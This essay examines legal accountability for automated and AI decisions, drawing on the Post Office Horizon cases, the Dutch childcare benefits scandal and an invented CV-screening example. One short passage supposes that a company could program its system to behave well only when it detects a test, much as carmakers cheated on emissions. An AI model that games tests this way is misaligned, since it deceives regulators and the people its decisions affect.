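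In the Post Office cases, only one side could look for such signs. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches. The defendants could see the shortfalls, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of software errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused shortfalls. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain.

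The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to disclose problems it knew about was another. With records of those problems, the defendants could have rebutted the presumption. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform, focusing on material that software generates rather than ordinary text messages or photographs. The consultation did not change the rule, so anyone preparing a case should check whether Parliament has changed it since.

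For an AI decision, the presumption supports a bank's claim that the model returned 580 on 9 September. It doesn't show that 580 was a sensible score for this applicant, because a model can run exactly as its developers intended and still predict badly.

### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a way for people to collect evidence before they sue. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to run up to 50 altered versions of their application through the version of the system that decided their case. They would see the new scores but not the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar "what-if" access, but Stewart adds rules for what the results would mean.

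In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Because this turns a rejection into a pass, she has grounds for an appeal, and the employer must explain why the year should matter. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for appeal, even if the result stayed the same. Maria would not win automatically, but the burden would move to the employer, much as it does in EU equality law.

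Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 about algorithms. In the disputes that had a result, people who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while people without such evidence succeeded in 1 of 11. Good explanations made little difference, and all four people who received a detailed explanation but no other evidence lost.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures can't show that access to evidence causes claimants to win. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. One researcher classified all the cases, and the paper's tables give different counts, 10 and 12, of people who lost without access. The classification also accounts for part of the result, because in borderline cases Stewart counted claimants as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim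 about the system, and such people would be more likely to win anyway.

The stronger argument for the right is that it's unfair for a person to lose merely because the other side has all the evidence. But access to that evidence isn't enough if the law gives the person no claim. In six of the cases, people had examined online platforms' algorithms in detail and still lost. Stewart attributes these losses to a US statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

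The right to test a system also raises practical problems. A company could program its system to behave well when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions, so regulators would have to run unannounced checks. Fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud systems. Many people would not know what to change when running a test. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded help, but admits that without them people might be unable to use the right in practice.

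The proposed rules don't solve the problem of chance results. If a language model has a 2% chance of changing its decision on any run, someone who submits 50 harmless variations has a 64% chance of seeing at least one change. The employer would then have to justify a change that happened by chance. Repeating each test several times would fix this, but would quickly use up the 50 attempts.

### Evidence from data access requests

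Workers in Europe already have a weaker version of this right. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, usually free of charge and without giving a reason. The drivers who won against Uber in Amsterdam in 2023 had started with such requests. Uber argued that they were abusing the right to pool their data and strengthen their bargaining position, but the Dutch courts disagreed. In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

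One person's data show only what the system recorded about that person, such as a fraud flag or a rating, so the drivers wanted to combine theirs to see how the system treated others. Companies may also answer late or send files that are hard to read.

The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, which are not yet law, would make such requests easier to refuse. An organisation could reject a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive. The Commission is partly concerned about people who provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation. But the privacy group noyb has warned that an employer could use the same wording against a dismissed worker who wants evidence for a tribunal. That worker may also be protecting their data, since checking whether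 a fraud flag is accurate serves that purpose even if the answer also helps in a lawsuit.

### What to get from the vendor

A decision maker that has to prove something needs to hold the evidence or have a contractual right to it. In the Workday case, the employers and the vendor could each refer the claimants to the other. That may delay a claim, but an employer that has to justify its own decision can't use data it can't retrieve.

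| What the decision maker may have to prove | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Which data and version produced the result | An export of each case's inputs, output and version, kept until the time limit for claims has passed |
| Why this person got this score | The main factors in each case, soon enough to meet the deadline for a notice |
| That the tool does not discriminate unlawfully | Permission to test it on the decision maker's own applicants, and test reports that the vendor agrees to disclose |
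| Who chose the criteria | A dated record of every setting and of who changed it |
| That the system worked properly | Prompt notice of known faults and of the decisions they may have affected |
| Any of these points in court | A duty to give evidence to courts and regulators, with confidentiality where necessary, even after the contract ends |

The record of settings protects both sides. The vendor can prove that it didn't choose the bank's threshold of 600, for example, and the bank can prove that it didn't ask for an update to change how the model weighs unpaid debts.

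Many vendors will refuse some of these terms, and a small employer has little power to insist. The employer can still save every score and notice itself, and run its own tests with invented applicants if the vendor allows them. Vendors often offer an indemnity instead, a promise to pay if the customer loses. This may cover the damages, but it won't help the employer explain to a tribunal why it rejected someone. If the vendor won't give the reasons for an individual score, the employer should not let that score decide who gets an interview.

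## How do the five qualities support or weaken one another?

A weakness in one of the five qualities often weakens others. If a vendor won't give an employer the reasons for a score, the employer can't explain a rejection based on it, and its recruiters can't check that rejection. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, several of the qualities failed at once, and strict consistency made the damage worse.

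### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs through an allowance. Toeslagen, then the benefits department of the tax authority, pays it in advance and often checks only later whether the parents were entitled to it. In 2013 the media exposed a benefits fraud by a Bulgarian gang, and politicians demanded a harder line. Toeslagen stopped payments to whole groups of parents and ordered many to repay large sums because of small mistakes. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

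From 2013, Toeslagen used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its report on how Toeslagen used nationality. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave each new one a score from 0 to 1. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8.

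A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents, but the official handling the case could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the official had known, for example, that the distance to the nursery had raised it, they could have checked the address. Instead, they had to search the file for a mistake that might not exist.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it received a higher score, although many foreign parents qualify for the allowance, including EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality. The data protection authority found that Toeslagen could have combined nationality with registration or residence status to better identify who was entitled. It therefore judged the indicator unnecessary and discriminatory, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

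Nobody could have discovered from a single case that the model used nationality to select people for extra checks. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not do this, but in April 2019 the head of Toeslagen admitted that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator then obtained eight scorecards, which listed the model's indicators and the points for each. They showed that the model had used nationality from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The tax authority said it had begun using nationality in 2013, but the regulator could not confirm the date because nobody had documented the model's earlier training.

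Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, adds that Toeslagen handled objections slowly and not independently of the official who made the first decision.

An "all or nothing" rule turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parents pay only €500 of the remaining €1,000. Toeslagen would demand the whole €9,000 back. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the unpaid 5% of the costs, it would have demanded €450.

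The statute did not require the harsher rule. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised that Toeslagen could set a lower allowance after looking at each case. Toeslagen chose the harsher rule anyway, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019. The government had earlier rejected a hardship clause for extreme cases, in effect because Toeslagen was supposed to "operate like a machine". The harsher rule was at least consistent, since it treated everyone who made the same mistake alike, but a proportionate rule would have been just as consistent.

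Toeslagen also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, which prevented them from getting an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found 94% of these labels unjustified by present-day criteria, in some cases because there was no clear evidence and in others because officials had not properly recorded the reason or had never given it to the parent.

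### How each gap hid the next

An official who didn't know why the model had selected an application couldn't tell the parent. Without knowing what was wrong, the parent couldn't correct it, so the objection was easy to reject. The rejected objections would then have made the original decisions look right to anyone who looked only at the results. Applications that officials wrongly recorded as incorrect could also have become training examples for the model.

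Scattered files made these problems hard to correct later. Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed's *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen* (2021), a report by the government's records inspectorate, found that Toeslagen kept no single file for each parent. Staff had to search at least 11 places, and assembling one file took about 400 hours at first, partly because they had to black out some of the data.

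Toeslagen had also destroyed about 9,000 appeal files after seven years or less instead of twelve. It destroyed 7,087 of them in 2020, when the scandal was already national news, according to the parliamentary answers in Omtzigt and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020). Toeslagen staff concluded in an internal memo that the department could not rebuild the files from its own systems. Parents would ultimately still have to prove their case, although Toeslagen would take into account that it had wrongly destroyed documents.

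Human involvement gave parents little protection. The officials who assessed the applications selected by the risk model couldn't see the reasons for its scores. Yet the regulator decided that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the model, because an official assessed every application it selected. The regulator decided this before the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. In 2024 the state's lawyer advised that automated risk selection probably can fall under Article 22.

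The model did not cause the whole scandal. According to the tax authority, the team that investigated childcare agencies did not use the model to choose its cases, and the all-or-nothing rule applied no matter how Toeslagen found a mistake. Without the nationality indicator, fewer foreign parents might have been checked, but the consequences of a mistake would have been just as harsh.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

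The dispute has since moved to the compensation. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without really being victims. The responsible state secretary, Palmen, rejected that figure in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)* (2026). Incomplete files make it harder to settle who is right.

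### One job application, from submission to appeal

An invented example shows how the five qualities can work together. A British company advertises for bookkeepers, and 400 men and 400 women apply. A language model reads each CV and extracts the applicant's years of bookkeeping experience. A formula gives five points per year, up to 50, and a written test is worth up to 50 more. The company automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60.

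Hanna worked as a bookkeeper for five years, looked after her children for the next five, and has been back at work for three. The model counts only the years since her break. She gets 15 points for experience and 40 for the test, a total of 55.

The company stores her CV as she sent it, along with the three years of experience extracted from it, the test result, the software versions and the score. In its rejection email, the company tells her how many points she got for experience and for the test, and that it counted three years of experience. Anyone with the record can check this explanation against the CV.

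Hanna replies that she has eight years' experience, so the recruiter who handles her appeal knows what to look for. The recruiter opens the CV, finds the earlier job and corrects the figure. Hanna's score rises to 80, and the company invites her to an interview.

The company also compares the original results for men and women. The system passed 200 men (50%) and 140 women (35%), a ratio of 0.70. The same version assessed every CV, so an update can't explain the gap. Hanna's case suggests that career breaks might. Of the 460 applicants the company rejected, 90 had a career break, and 70 of those were women. Recruiters read these 90 CVs and find that 50 of the applicants, including Hanna, should have passed.

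Of the 50 misread CVs, 42 are from women and 8 are from men. With those scores corrected, 45.5% of all the women who applied and 52% of all the men pass, a ratio of 0.875. The company still has to find out what explains the rest of the gap. It changes the model's instructions, then tests the new version on the 50 misread CVs and a sample of others before using it again.

### The same appeal with one quality missing

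Without an explanation, Hanna learns only that other candidates were a better match. She might appeal by describing her motivation, which would not lead a recruiter to the missing job. The company would also struggle to show that it gave her the information UK law requires about the decision.

Suppose instead that the company has no usable record. It knows that Hanna scored 55, but it has deleted her CV and the extracted figure. She can send the CV again, but the recruiter can't tell whether the first version included the earlier job, so the company can't prove that she left it out. It also can't find the other 49 people.

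Without human review, software handles the appeal by rescoring the same CV, which gets 55 every time. The record and the email contain everything needed to find the mistake, but nobody has the power to act on it. Brandes points out that a good record makes a challenge possible but doesn't create a right to challenge or a procedure for it. The company's defence fails because UK law entitles Hanna to human intervention.

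Inconsistency mainly weakens the group statistics. Suppose the company updates the model halfway through hiring, and the pass rate for both sexes falls from 60% to 30%. If most of the men applied before the update and most of the women after it, women will have a much lower pass rate overall. Unless the company recorded which version scored each applicant, it can't show that each version treated men and women alike. It may waste weeks looking for a bias in the CVs, or wrongly blame the update for a real bias.

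If the company never tests for fairness, Hanna still wins her appeal, but the other 49 stay rejected unless they complain too. One of the women may then claim indirect discrimination. Hanna's successful appeal would help that woman's claim, because it proves the company knew the model could overlook work before a career break.

The importance of each quality therefore depends on the stage. Hanna needs an explanation before she appeals and a person with authority once she does. The company needs consistent scoring and group statistics to find people who never complained. It also needs the record throughout, but somebody has to read it before any error it shows can be corrected.

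### When the qualities conflict

Discretion can undermine consistency. Suppose an applicant kept a charity's accounts for five years without pay, and one recruiter counts this as experience but another doesn't. The company could forbid exceptions, but then it would reject some good bookkeepers. A better compromise is to let recruiters make exceptions, have them write down the reason, and apply the same reason to later applicants. Somebody then has to reconcile the exceptions, and people the company rejected before the first exception may fairly ask it to reconsider them.

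Testing for fairness requires data that privacy law restricts. Toeslagen could lawfully use nationality to determine whether someone was entitled to the allowance, but the way it used nationality in the risk model was unlawful. An employer can ask applicants for their ethnicity on a voluntary form, store the answers separately and show them only to the people who test for bias. Because the form is voluntary, the data will be incomplete. If 40 applicants belong to a minority and 24 of them answer, a single person changes the group's pass rate by about four percentage points. People who expect discrimination may also be the least willing to answer.

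US employment law expressly forbids the company from closing the gap between men and women by adding points to every woman's score, which would treat men worse because of their sex. Correcting the misread CVs is safer because the same rule applies to everyone, and it also helps eight men. It doesn't close the whole gap, so the company could also stop awarding points for experience beyond five years, which would help people who took career breaks. But if longer experience makes better bookkeepers, this change would lead to weaker hires.

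Detailed logs help people prove mistakes but also expose their private lives. A Toeslagen employee deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing the GDPR, so the regulator could not establish how often staff had run these searches or how they had used the results. Restricting access to old data is a reasonable alternative to deleting it, provided someone remembers that the data exists.

The Dutch finance ministry had a digital vault meant to limit staff access to old data and prevent its wrongful destruction. In spring 2026 the ministry rediscovered the vault, which held tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). It was already known that the committee behind the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a second inquiry, had not received some documents it should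 have. An organisation that uses such a vault must pay for a searchable index and security for as long as it keeps the data.

A simple explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its result. In the Dutch model, only a combination of indicators led to a high score, so telling a parent "you live far from the nursery" would have been easy to understand but misleading. If an applicant falls 30 points short and the four largest factors account for only 12 of them, a notice listing those four leaves 18 points unexplained. The organisation can send a short notice, say in it that the list is incomplete, and provide the full breakdown on request. It then has to keep the two versions consistent, and many people will read only the short one.

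### What the list leaves out

None of the five qualities guarantees that a decision is accurate. Suppose the company later looks at the bookkeepers it hired. Managers rate as good 30 of the 50 who scored between 60 and 70, and 30 of the 50 who scored above 90. The score didn't predict which hires managers would rate as good. The company can't know how the people it rejected would have done, but it has little reason to think that its pass mark separated good bookkeepers from bad ones. It may have explained, reviewed and recorded every rejection properly and treated men and women equally. Many of its decisions would still be wrong, though they could be lawful, since private employers in Britain may generally use a poor test that doesn't discriminate.

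A public body can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 2022 the Dutch tax office sent estimated bills to around 79,000 people who had not filed a return after two reminders. Government inspectors criticised the office for overcharging thousands of them (Darroch, 2026, *Tax office criticised for overestimating income for late payers*). Explaining the estimates clearly and keeping complete records would not have made them more accurate.

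A criterion can make a model more accurate and still be irrelevant or unlawful. The tax authority removed nationality from the risk model because it no longer helped predict incorrect applications, which implies that it once did. The regulator still found the use of nationality unlawful for the whole period it could document. An organisation therefore has to show how each criterion relates to the decision, as well as how it affects the model's accuracy.

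The Dutch tax authority has apparently still not done this for many of its systems. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an opinion piece by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the regulator found no adequate justification for half of the selection algorithms it examined. The tax authority objected that the regulator had only questioned whether the algorithms were lawful.

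The decision maker also needs legal authority. Suppose a statute grants a heating allowance to everyone with an income below €30,000 and bars the agency from adding conditions. To cut spending, the agency refuses anyone with more than €5,000 in savings. A woman with an income of €22,000 and savings of €8,000 applies, and the agency's software recommends refusing her.

A decision can have all five qualities and rest on accurate data, yet still be unlawful. Suppose an agency bases a decision on a savings limit that it had no power to add. It tells the woman affected exactly why it made the decision. It applies the limit to everyone and finds no disadvantage for any protected group in its tests. An experienced official with the power to overrule the software reads her file and agrees with the recommendation, and the agency records every step. None of this gives the agency the power to add the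 limit.

A person affected by the decision can at least learn from the explanation which rule to challenge. But courts don't always stop an agency from going further than its statute requires. The Dutch Council of State, for example, upheld an all-or-nothing rule against parents for years, although the statute didn't require it.

A good record and a fair group ratio cannot make up for missing legal authority. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes first ruling out any use of AI that violates minimum rights, and only then comparing the remaining options on performance and governance. The framework is conceptual and no experiment has tested it, but the order makes sense for legal authority as well. The agency should have asked whether the statute allowed a savings limit before it paid anyone to build, explain or test software that applied one.
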